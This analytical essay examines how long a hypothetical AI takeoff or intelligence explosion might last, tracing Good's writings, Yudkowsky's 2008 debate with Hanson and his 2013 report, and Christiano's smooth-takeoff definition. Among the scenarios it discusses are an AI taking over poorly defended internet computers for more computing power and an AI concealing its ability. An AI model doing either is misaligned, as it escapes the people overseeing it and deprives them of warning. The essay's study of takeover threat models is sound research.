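# Hard takeoff and the "overnight" intelligence explosion: what was claimed, what was attacked, and how fast is too fast to correct

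## What "takeoff" means and how its length is measured

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, until they far exceed human ability. In the version most people have heard, a machine goes from human level to superintelligence overnight, in a few hours or a day.

Researchers call the passage between those two levels a takeoff. A reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate, defines it as the process by which an artificial intelligence (AI) goes from some threshold, often "human-level", to being superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. The length of a takeoff is separate from "timelines", the usual word for how long it will take to reach the threshold. Someone could expect human-level AI to be fifty years away and the takeoff that follows to last a week.

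A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Authors differ on how much better it must be. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

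Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's work on AI makes the next AI better at that same work, is supposed to drive a machine up this ladder. The word "self" is misleading. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AI speeding up its own research and development, and explains in a footnote that "self" refers only to the structure of the loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts both an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system, which then builds a third. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) departs furthest from the popular picture of a single program rewriting itself, because its loop can run through many AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres. The same paper requires that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making further improvements. A laboratory has not shown this if its programmers merely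 write code faster with an AI's help.

None of these definitions specifies a length of time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a working definition of an intelligence explosion in which AI develops more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process sustains itself without human intervention. This definition doesn't specify a length of time either, so the process could run for a week or for thirty years.

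### Four properties under the word "hard"

The overnight version is the extreme case of a "hard" takeoff, or "foom". These terms are most closely associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used "fast" to mean weeks or hours. Reference works use the term more broadly. The LessWrong entry gives "minutes, days, or months" and describes the increase in capability as fast, abrupt and local. Speed, abruptness and locality are separate properties, and writers often add that the takeoff will come without warning.

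Speed is the calendar time between the start and end of a takeoff, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known categories sort takeoffs by speed alone. Even so, people use the speed terms inconsistently. In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, daveshap gives "days or even hours" as the original meaning of a fast takeoff and dismisses the idea as science fiction, then applies the same phrase to a trend he expects to play out over about three years. He is a commentator and not an authority on the history, but his usage is fairly representative of how people now use the term.

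Discontinuity is a jump away from the earlier trend. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, treats continuity as a measure of surprise, separate from speed. If capability doubles in a month, then in a week, then in a day, the takeoff is very fast but may still follow a predictable curve. A slow takeoff can contain sudden breakthroughs with years of ordinary progress between them.

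Confusing a smooth takeoff with a long one has caused misunderstandings, according to the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised "slow takeoff" for a smooth takeoff, and many readers thought he meant a long one. The post suggests that a smooth takeoff may well be shorter than a sharp one, because AI contributes to AI research throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff hardly anyone seriously applies AI to that research until near the end. A commenter gives a hypothetical example in which the first AI able to transform the economy requires 3 × 10³³ computing operations and a superintelligence requires 10³⁴. Developers get from one to the other by scaling up, without a jump, but they need only about three times the computation and might have it within a year.

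Christiano's own test measures growth in world output rather than the time between two levels of machine ability. The blogger Scott Alexander reports the claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*: world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so a "slow" takeoff in this sense is still faster than anything in economic history. Economic output can also lag behind capability. Yudkowsky's example was that regulators can keep a working self-driving car off the road for years, during which it adds nothing to output.

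Locality is about whether one project takes off or the whole economy does. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people building on one another's inventions, while Yudkowsky expected a single system to pull away from everyone else. One commenter on the LessWrong post would drop "fast" and "slow" and ask only whether the takeoff is concentrated in one AI, company or country or spread over many. A short takeoff leaves rivals less time to catch up, as CeSIA notes. But speed doesn't determine locality, since one firm could extend its lead over twenty years, or a hundred firms could advance together within one year.

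Warning matters most to anyone who hopes to intervene, and it is the property people most readily infer from the others. Alexander's summary makes the usual inference that in a slow takeoff the danger becomes obvious before the situation is desperate, while in a fast one the conventional view is still that powerful AI is thirty years away when it arrives. But in his gloss on Yudkowsky's reply, smooth progress can also come with little warning. His example is an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, in a world that can measure it only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the underlying rate of progress is the same. If an AI concealed its ability for a while, the published record would look even flatter. A longer takeoff doesn't guarantee warning either, because extra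 days or months help only "if you know the takeoff is happening", as a commenter on the LessWrong post puts it. A later section discusses the correction time, which is how long people would need once they did know.

The four properties tend to occur together, so it makes sense to have one word for them. But refuting one does not refute the others. A long record of smooth technological trends is some evidence against a discontinuity, but by itself it is no evidence that the takeoff will be long or that anyone will notice it in time.

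### One curve, several durations

A takeoff has no natural starting point, so speed is not the easiest of the four to pin down, even though it is only a number of days or years. A calculation illustrates this.

Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Now let computers do the engineering, beginning at human speed. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the next takes six months, the next takes three months, and so on. The intervals add up to a finite total:

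2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain before the limit, at which the idealised speed becomes infinite.

| Doublings completed | Speed (human = 1) | Time since human speed | Time left before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 6 months |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 years | 23 days |
| 9 | 512 | 3.992 years | 2.9 days |
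| 12 | 4,096 | 3.999 years | 8.6 hours |

The measured length of a takeoff depends on where the clock starts, even for the same machines on the same curve. If it starts at human speed, the takeoff lasts four years. If it starts after nine doublings, the takeoff lasts less than three days, and if it starts after twelve, it is correct to say that the takeoff happened overnight. The length also depends on the end point. If "far beyond human" means a thousandfold speed-up, the machines reach it at the tenth doubling, about a day and a half before the limit. If it means an eightfold speed-up, they reach it after three and a half years, with six months of the process left. If time is measured at the machines' own speed, every doubling takes two years and the series never ends.

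This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that each doubling requires the same amount of work as the last, that only the speed of the designers limits progress, and that physics sets no limit on speed. Chalmers points out that physics certainly does set a limit. He also distinguishes a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion and observes that either could occur without the other. The series above is only about speed, since a machine that thinks 512 times as fast as a person need not think any better.

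Chalmers traces the general idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, and Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years. In his equations, the rate of improvement is proportional to the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, and that community grows with the money spent on machines and the computing power each dollar buys. The community's size then reaches infinity in under five years with heavy spending and in more than twenty with light spending. Solomonoff did not believe this result, writing that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he settled for a growth factor of at least 100 in about eleven years.

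The series that starts with two years came from Yudkowsky in November 1996. On the 16th, Yudkowsky (1996) claimed in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a post to a futurist mailing list, that computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". Two days later, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the web page from which Chalmers quotes the successive intervals, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. Another post to the list that month, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, starts from eighteen months instead of two years and arrives at three years instead of four, since the total is always twice the first interval.

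Hanson (1996) objected at once in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answering that computer power is not smartness and that Yudkowsky had given no real argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Yudkowsky had confidently presented the series to him as an argument, but later withdrew it as one. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) called it an introduction to explosive growth and positive feedback, and conceded that as an actual scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation". Chalmers notes that by 2010 the web page was labeled "obsolete".

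### Where people start and stop the clock

Actual forecasts have the same ambiguity as the toy series. Alexander, summarising Yudkowsky's view in Astral Codex Ten, wrote that the process could take from a few hours to a few years, "depending on what point you measured from", but not decades. As in the table, that range could come from measuring a single expected course of events from different starting points, without any doubt about what will happen.

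Yudkowsky's 1998 post gives a similar range with a different meaning. He put the Singularity "somewhere between one hour and one year" after the arrival of an AI with more than human scientific and technological ability, running on as much computing power as a human brain. Because he had fixed the starting point, the spread reflects uncertainty about the process itself. He admitted that he had only an amateur's grasp of the fast technologies the process depended on.

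Solomonoff's estimate roughly doubles if the count starts earlier. His eleven years begin when the artificial research community matches the human one. He allowed about ten years before that to build ten thousand copies of the first machine with human problem-solving ability in several fields, so counting from that first machine gives about 21 years. Chalmers splits the passage into two steps, from AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++, and allows "within decades" for each as a cautious figure. He thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, and mentions that some people would say "within days" or less for the second step. A reader who counts those days from the first human-level machine gets the overnight version, which no author claimed.

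Forecasters still haven't agreed on how to measure the length of a takeoff. One commenter on the LessWrong post says it could start, for example, when AI doubles the pace of AI research or when it multiplies that pace by ten, and could end as late as when AI reaches the limits of intelligence. The commenter adds that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another.

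People can disagree about whether takeoff has already begun. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that some version of the loop operates today, since AI companies report that their own AI speeds up their research, but the field has no agreed measure of how far that research has been automated. Someone who dates takeoff from the first measurable speed-up could say that it has begun. Tadepalli reserves the term "software-driven intelligence explosion" for a loop strong enough to accelerate progress even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers, and someone who dates takeoff from that point could say that it hasn't started yet.

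The commenter measures takeoff by naming a start and an end and giving the time between them. The interval he cares about most begins when senior government officials realize what is coming and ends when a set of AI systems becomes capable of taking over the world together. He grants that both points are vague and depend on who is in office as well as on the AI systems. He uses this interval because governments could still take unprecedented action during it.

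## Good's intelligence explosion: a rate of progress with no stated duration

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. He returned to the idea several times between 1951 and 1970, usually briefly and in a work about something else. The version people quote is a single paragraph in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper mostly about how brains and artificial neural networks might store and recall meanings.

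The paragraph starts from a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
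4. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

An article in Gizmodo calls this "a simple and elegant proof". It is certainly simple, but as a proof it lacks a premise.

The step from the definition to better machines is reasonable enough. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine as well as they could, a better designer could presumably improve on it, unless it was already as good as a machine can be. Good's argument is weaker when it moves from better machines to an explosion. The second machine is a better designer than the first, but its job may be harder because the first has already made the easy improvements. Progress will hold steady or accelerate only if each gain in ability makes the next gain at least as easy as the last, and Good did not argue that it would.

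Suppose that the first redesign takes a year. If each redesign takes half as long as the one before, the series finishes within two years. If each takes the same time, a better machine appears every year. If each takes twice as long, the tenth redesign alone takes 512 years. Only the first case looks much like an explosion, but the numbered premises are true in all three. Machines are also far ahead of people in all three, because the first machine is by definition far ahead before any redesign begins.

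One remark in the 1965 paper gives the missing premise a little support. Good thought that money and complexity could substitute for ingenuity in design, so a carelessly designed machine with 10¹³ components might do as well as a well-designed one with 10⁹. On those figures, a good designer could save 99.99% of the parts, which leaves a lot of room for better design. But the figures are a guess about a one-time saving, and they don't show that a second ten-thousandfold saving would be as easy to find.

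In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1962 essay for the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*, Good had also considered a reason why greater intelligence might be hard to reach. A brain with too many neurons might have insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", just as a business or a country can grow too large. That would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are. Good preferred other explanations, for example that the head may already be as large as it can be without making the body top-heavy, a limit that a machine would not share. An editorial comment at the end of the essay adds that some problems, such as psychical research, may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The same objection would apply to machine design if that also proved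 intractable.

### Where the explosion begins

In Good's 1965 argument, the machine that starts the explosion is already ultraintelligent, so the takeoff from human level happens before the explosion. Good discussed that earlier step separately and estimated its cost, but not how long it would take. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could have an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

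Good's 1962 essay has an even smaller gap. Good observed that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and a "baby Newton" only a small percentage more than that. In 1965 he replaced the lizard with an ape and said that most of the struggle would lie in matching the ape's intelligence.

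Both versions imply that the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is small compared with the gap between nothing and an ordinary person. This is an argument for expecting a short takeoff, and later writers have used it as one. Good drew a conclusion only about cost, which doesn't determine how long the work would take. Doubling the spending could mean buying a second machine the same afternoon or continuing construction for ten more years.

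Good also expected that such a machine would have to be trained much like a baby, first by demonstration with reward and punishment, and later by conversation. People would ask the baby Newton to design a larger and more economical machine only after they had educated it and taught it how it was built. He didn't estimate how long this education would take, though he wanted the machine he described in 1965 to be good at ordinary language partly so that its instructor could teach it rapidly.

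### "Giant strides every month"

In 1962, Good came closest to describing how fast the explosion would be. He wrote that once the educated machine was working on its successor, there would be "an explosive development in science". Work on many urgent problems, including medicine and the retrieval of information, would "make giant strides every month", and people might no longer do the leading research. In a note, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

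This definition compares the explosion with the history of science but sets no duration. Suppose the fastest-moving science on record took ten years to double its knowledge. A science that doubled its knowledge in one year would meet the definition, and so would one that doubled it in a day. The definition also has no end point, so even an exact rate would not be enough to calculate a duration.

"Every month" implies that the strides continue for some months, which is hard to reconcile with an overnight event. This is weak evidence, though, because the phrase describes progress in fields like medicine. The machines' own ability could rise much faster, if only because medical progress is limited by how long patients take to recover.

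Other details of the essay also fit a longer process. Good expected the machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots, and then to suggest political and economic remedies. He also imagined that the first two machines might be built in America and Russia, and that they would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join into a single machine. In an overnight explosion, the first machine would probably have far surpassed the second before any summit could take place. These speculations are half-serious and it would be unfair to treat them as a schedule, but they show that he was not picturing one machine suddenly pulling away from everybody else.

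Good's 1965 paper gives no duration for the intelligence explosion, although it gives durations for other things. A group of neurons stays active for about half a second, a spoken sentence lasts perhaps ten seconds, and medium-term memory covers up to about a month. The only word Good uses for the pace of self-improvement is "gradually". He was responding to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. "Gradually" here distinguishes piecemeal upgrading from outright replacement, so it is weak evidence that he expected the upgrading to be slow. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises the 1965 paper as having machines "quickly" leave human intelligence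 behind, but they added the word "quickly" themselves.

One of Good's estimates could have supported a much faster explosion. In both works he put electronic components at about a million times the speed of neurons. A machine that thought a million times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds, but Good never made that calculation. In 1962 he used the figure only to suggest that he might have overestimated the machine's cost. In 1965 he weighed it against the brain's parallelism, with billions of neurons working at once, and concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. On that view, the speed of the components partly makes up for having fewer of them, so the machine as a whole wouldn't necessarily think a million times faster than a person.

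### The dates he gave

Good was more willing to guess when the machine would arrive. In 1962 he wrote that, "for what it is worth", his guess for "when all this will come to pass" was 1978. The date is more naturally read as a rough marker for the whole prospect, although "all this" covers the machine, the explosion in science and apparently the summit conference too, so a reader could take him to mean that everything would happen within one year. The only period of years the essay gives is for human programmers' work on artificial intelligence, which he expected to expand exponentially for about the next eight years.

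Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work requiring a large memory and a little intelligence. These machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, mostly without inspiration. He suggested, quite casually, that the main hope of an explosion would then rest on specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that there was no ceiling. The "unquestionably" in his argument is much more confident, but it applies to a different claim, that an explosion would follow if people could build the machine.

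By 1965 Good had loosened his forecast, calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also expected that by about 1980 the feats of people working closely with computers would attract large grants for further development, so he had evidently dropped the 1978 date. The abstract of his *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) repeats the expectation of an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades" and, like the earlier works, gives no duration for what would follow.

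The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. This counts against Good as a forecaster of when such a machine would be built, but it is not evidence about how long a takeoff would last.

### "Docile enough"

Good famously wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings often drop the condition. For example, a page of Good quotations on the website organism.earth ends the sentence at "ever make". Good was partly to blame, because he left the condition out when he repeated the claim in the paper's conclusions.

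Good's condition that the machine be docile applies to the last invention, not to the explosion. A machine that is not docile can still design better machines, which can design others, but people would need at least one more invention, a means of control. The condition is also odd as a safety measure, because people are supposed to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they must already be able to trust its answer. They also need enough time to ask, understand the answer and act on it. Good did not discuss how much time that would take, and without a duration for the explosion he had no way to tell whether there would be enough.

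Good worried about control from early on. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture published through IBM, already describes machines designing better machines until an "explosion" occurs. Whether this led to utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under United Nations control, in case several came into conflict. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later, Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, valued the machine at a million times as much, and added that "the sign is uncertain". In 1970 he proposed an association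 to deal with the dangers. None of these warnings depended on the explosion being fast.

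## Yudkowsky's hard takeoff: weeks or hours

Good gave no duration. In a blog post on recursive self-improvement on 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that AI was likely at some point to make a fast, local jump in capability, and that "fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The popular story's short timescale therefore has a basis in his claim, but it includes only the hours and omits the weeks. The popular story also usually measures the time from human-level AI, whereas he measured it from the point when a machine's improvements to itself begin to set off further improvements, which could happen earlier.

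The post was part of his debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky said most critics disputed the word "fast" while Hanson disputed "local", and he meant to answer both. He used "FOOM" to mean a machine far smarter than anything else around, able to produce within a short time technology that would take people decades. He thought this would probably include molecular nanotechnology (machinery with atomic precision), which the AI might obtain by ordering custom proteins over the internet from laboratories that deliver in 72 hours. A single order would take three days, so even in his own example "hours" can only describe the rise in the machine's ability, and the effects on the world would take longer.

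The idea was at least ten years old by then. In 1998 a critic on the Extropians mailing list wrote that the history of human intelligence shows sharp changes in growth rates but not in levels, so it gives little support to scenarios of "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky answered that he was reasoning from an equation, y′ = P(y), and not from historical analogy. The equation means that the rate of progress depends on the progress already made.

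### Reinvested improvement

The 2008 posts explain the equation with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the yearly return. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the growth depends on how much the owner already holds:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)

At 10% a year for thirty years, the first owner collects interest worth three times the original bond, while the second ends up with about twenty bonds.

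An AI reinvests when it improves a part of itself that it uses for making improvements. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that stores its memories with algorithm X. Somebody asks it to write a better algorithm, which looks like any other programming problem, but the AI can install the result in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory. People have never been able to rewrite the way their own neurons store memories, and they invented farming, science and computers with much the same brains.

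In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky stated the rule in general form, rewriting a process that improves with time, y = F(t), as dy/dt = F(y). The reply was that which AIs would behave this way is then an open question. The units are also a problem. F was a function of time and is now a function of ability, so someone has to decide how much ability counts as one year. The rule doesn't specify that conversion, and the speed of the takeoff depends on it.

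### "Flatline or blow up"

Yudkowsky based his prediction of what would follow on two long historical processes. Natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace; the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Humans, with roughly constant brains, then accumulated knowledge at an exponential pace or faster. He argued that if this knowledge could also be used to improve the brain itself, progress "should either flatline or blow up". Progress at a human pace would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compared this to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole.

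He had examples of the flatline. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code once and become perhaps 50% faster, but repeating the process gains nothing more. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, improved some of them, used those to make a few more improvements and then stopped improving. He had no example of runaway self-improvement in a machine, so that half of the claim rests on the historical argument. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later LessWrong notice, summarises the post as calling the likelihood of human-scale progress "unbelievably low". Yudkowsky was slightly more careful in the post itself, where he admitted some small loopholes, for example that intelligent design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

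One commenter replied that the dichotomy is convincing only if nothing in the loop slows progress. He thought research confined to one problem usually brings logarithmic returns, so steady progress takes exponentially growing effort. Yudkowsky thought history already nearly rules out a law of diminishing returns. He asked the commenter to name another plausible brake and explain why an AI wouldn't simply remove it.

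### Sudden gains

The next day's post, on hard takeoff, adds several reasons to expect jumps. Yudkowsky begins with the gap between chimpanzees and people, whose brains have similar gross anatomy. He says this only "lightly" suggests that a few last changes to a mind can make it far more powerful, because evolution had millions of years to make many changes.

His next case is a sudden gain in computing power. An AI running on a thousand processors calculates that the improvements it already has in mind will take fifty years, so for practical purposes it has stopped improving. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents more cloud computing. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make such an AI only ten times as fast at improving itself, which would cut the fifty years to five.

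He did not do this division, and he expected the gain to compound, since every later improvement to the code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware. He compared the process to piling up uranium until a chain reaction sustains itself. That may be right, but shortening fifty years to one week takes a speed-up of about 2,600 times, and the extra computers provide only a factor of ten. Recursion has to provide the remaining factor of 260, and he gave no number for it.

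Yudkowsky's best reason for expecting weeks or hours instead of years is unused hardware. Processors in 2008 took about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. He suspected that the brain's parallelism exists mostly to make up for this slowness. If so, a medium-sized computer cluster with the right program could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power. Nobody knew how to write that program, so discovering it could suddenly allow high-grade thought to run at computer speed. This argument does bear on the pace of a takeoff, not only on the shape of the curve. But the ratio of twenty million to one compares single steps, so it is little help in estimating how many processor steps it takes to do the work of one neural step. A commenter also rejected the premise, arguing that the brain's parallelism is real computation, more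 like that of a graphics processor.

The last jump comes when the AI can do AI theory. Yudkowsky's test was whether it could rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook. He expected an AI to gain this ability, and "the real FOOM" to occur, around the time its architecture approached the human level, although a smaller cascade might start earlier. A commenter saw that this could make the takeoff less dangerous. If nothing dramatic happens until a machine can rewrite a textbook, people might have years or even decades of warning while machines get better at simpler work.

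Yudkowsky ended by saying that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively, because there would be too many jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and recursion would amplify even small irregularities. "So I stick to qualitative predictions", he wrote, and his prediction was "AI go FOOM".

### From the shape of the curve to the clock

"Weeks or hours" is a quantity, however, and it has to come from somewhere. Suppose that improvement is even more strongly recursive than compound interest. Let I be a machine's ability, with I = 1 at the start, and let

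dI/dt = kI²

The solution is I = 1/(1 − kt), which goes to infinity at time 1/k. That takes two years if k is 0.5 per year and about a week if k is 50 per year. The two curves differ only in the scale of the time axis.

The constant is the rate at which the machine improves itself at the start, as a fraction of its ability per year. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain takes for three values of the constant, first with ordinary compound growth and then with the equation above.

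| k (per year) | Starting pace | Thousandfold gain if dI/dt = kI | Thousandfold gain if dI/dt = kI² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14% a day | 14 years | 2 years |
| 50 | 14% a day | 50 days | 7 days |
| 1,000 | 11% an hour | 2.5 days | 9 hours |

Replacing compound growth with the more explosive equation shortens the takeoff by a factor of about seven, while raising the constant from 0.5 to 1,000 shortens it by a factor of two thousand. For an overnight takeoff, the first self-improving machine would have to become about a tenth more capable within its first hour of work. Recursion doesn't imply that rate, which depends on how quickly someone can find, program and test an improvement to an AI.

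Readers raised the problem in the comments under the post. One wrote that if Yudkowsky could make no quantitative predictions, he couldn't say that the takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Another asked why he didn't estimate m, the constant in his bond equation. This reader argued that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one.

### The narrow range

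Yudkowsky answered the first of these commenters by comparing the problem to forecasting the path of the asteroid Estimating the size of the keyhole that Apophis must pass through to hit the Earth is much easier than predicting exactly where the asteroid will go. In the same way, he could not say how fast an AI would improve, but he could say that human timescales occupy a small part of the possibilities. He concluded that an AI would almost certainly improve so slowly that it seemed stuck or so fast that it seemed to explode. He added that temperatures fit for life are also rare in the universe, though people think of them as normal because they have experienced nothing else.

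This is a better argument than the one about diminishing returns, because it concerns the constant. A human timescale doesn't require a special law of returns. Suppose the rate of improvement is I raised to some power, with a constant of 1 a year. A thousandfold gain then takes about 61 years if the power is 0.5, seven years if it is 1 and two years if it is 1.5. Only the second is exponential, but each takeoff would fit within a human lifetime. The keyhole is narrow only if the constant could just as easily have been millions of times larger or smaller.

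Yudkowsky later put numbers on this in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions near the end of his collected debate with Hanson. He measured time in the successive steps of a processor running at two billion steps a second. A week is about 10¹⁵ steps and a century about 10¹⁹, and he called this whole range "a narrow window".

The human range, from a week to a century, is too wide to call a keyhole, though how wide it is depends on the alternatives. Suppose that every power of ten between one second and the age of the universe is equally likely, which favours Yudkowsky's argument because it gives seconds as much weight as years. The human range then gets about 21% of the probability, and anything shorter than a week gets 33%. Counting only takeoffs that finish within a century, the human range gets 39%.

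There is also little reason to spread the probability so evenly. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid hits a keyhole because they have measured its orbit and know how large their errors are. Nobody had measured anything comparable for self-improving AI. People also choose the conditions under which an AI first improves itself, including the hardware, the budget and the length of the experiments, much as they heat their houses to temperatures that are rare in the universe. The commenter who had objected to the missing numbers argued similarly in reply that humans will do all the early work on an AI, possibly for many years, and that it will then still depend for a time on the human economy, for example for its parts. The first stretch of the takeoff could therefore well last months or years, though later progress could still happen at machine speed.

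In the same list of positions, Yudkowsky conceded that his core argument "does not require one-week speed" and would still hold if a FOOM took two years. Retellings of hard takeoff seldom mention this concession, although two years is well inside the range of durations he had expected AI to miss. When Hanson objected that the world might then have a year to destroy the machine, Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". This version of the argument requires the project to stay secret, because it can no longer rely on speed alone.

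### What changed by 2013

Yudkowsky's fullest later statement is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it he no longer wrote "weeks or hours", but said that the time between an AI beginning sustained self-improvement and becoming superintelligent "might be months or years, or days or seconds". This range is wider at both ends and includes the years he had explicitly excluded in 2008. In support of the short end, he pointed out that a second is a long time for a processor that takes billions of steps per second.

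In a footnote, he wrote that some AIs might need centuries to reach superintelligence, but that they wouldn't matter because a project that started later on a faster path would overtake them. This is a good reason to expect the first takeoff to be faster than most possible ones, but it doesn't establish an absolute speed, since even the fastest project could take years.

The 2013 report also distinguishes the size of each gain from the time it takes to reinvest it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes before shutting it down. The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. With the same multiplication factor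 but no reliance on delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's growth would similarly depend on whether it relied on slow or fast ways of improving itself. Yudkowsky wrote that an investment returning 1.001 times the stake every hour is far better than one returning a hundred times the stake every year, if the investor can keep reinvesting. Over a year, the hourly investment grows more than six thousandfold.

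His scenario therefore depends on an AI finding improvements that it can make quickly, by rewriting its software or by renting or stealing existing computers. It would fail if the AI had to wait for a new chip factory. He called such an AI "prompt supercritical", after the reactor without the delay. This explains why the timescale might be short more clearly than anything in the 2008 posts, although the length of a cycle is still unmeasured.

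The report does work through one case with a real-world number. It repeats the doubling series from the 1996 mailing list, in which the first doubling of computing speed takes 18 months and the whole series takes 36. That calculation updates the researchers' speed only at each doubling. If they speed up continuously, computing speed follows the equation dI/dt = kI², with k at about 0.46 a year, and diverges after 26 months. So even this highly idealised calculation gives two to three years.

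Yudkowsky did not offer that as his forecast. He expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, and chess gives some support for this. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated around 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. But human programmers made those gains over several years, so the comparison doesn't show how long an AI would take to find improvements of that size in itself.

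Yudkowsky kept much of his 2008 argument. He still relied on the steady evolution of human brains, and added that people reason so badly in psychological experiments that there is plenty of room for better reasoning. He still expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck or to break through, though he now described minds on the border between the two that make slow but significant progress while moving towards the explosion. He conceded again that his model made only "vague qualitative predictions". He also complained that Hanson, who expected the next economic era to double its output in between a month and a year, claimed to know too much, a complaint that would apply equally to "weeks or hours".

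For all these durations, Yudkowsky assumes that the AI is trying to improve as fast as possible and that nobody is deliberately holding it back. They therefore reflect an upper limit on speed, which people might choose not to approach. He wanted to settle this limit first because it determines whether restraint is worth the trouble. If even the fastest possible ascent were slow, there would be little point in designing an AI that waits for its programmers to check each step.

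## Bostrom's three durations and why he drew them

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave three ranges for how long a takeoff could last and described each by what people could still do during it. He tied speed to human response more directly than Good or Yudkowsky had.

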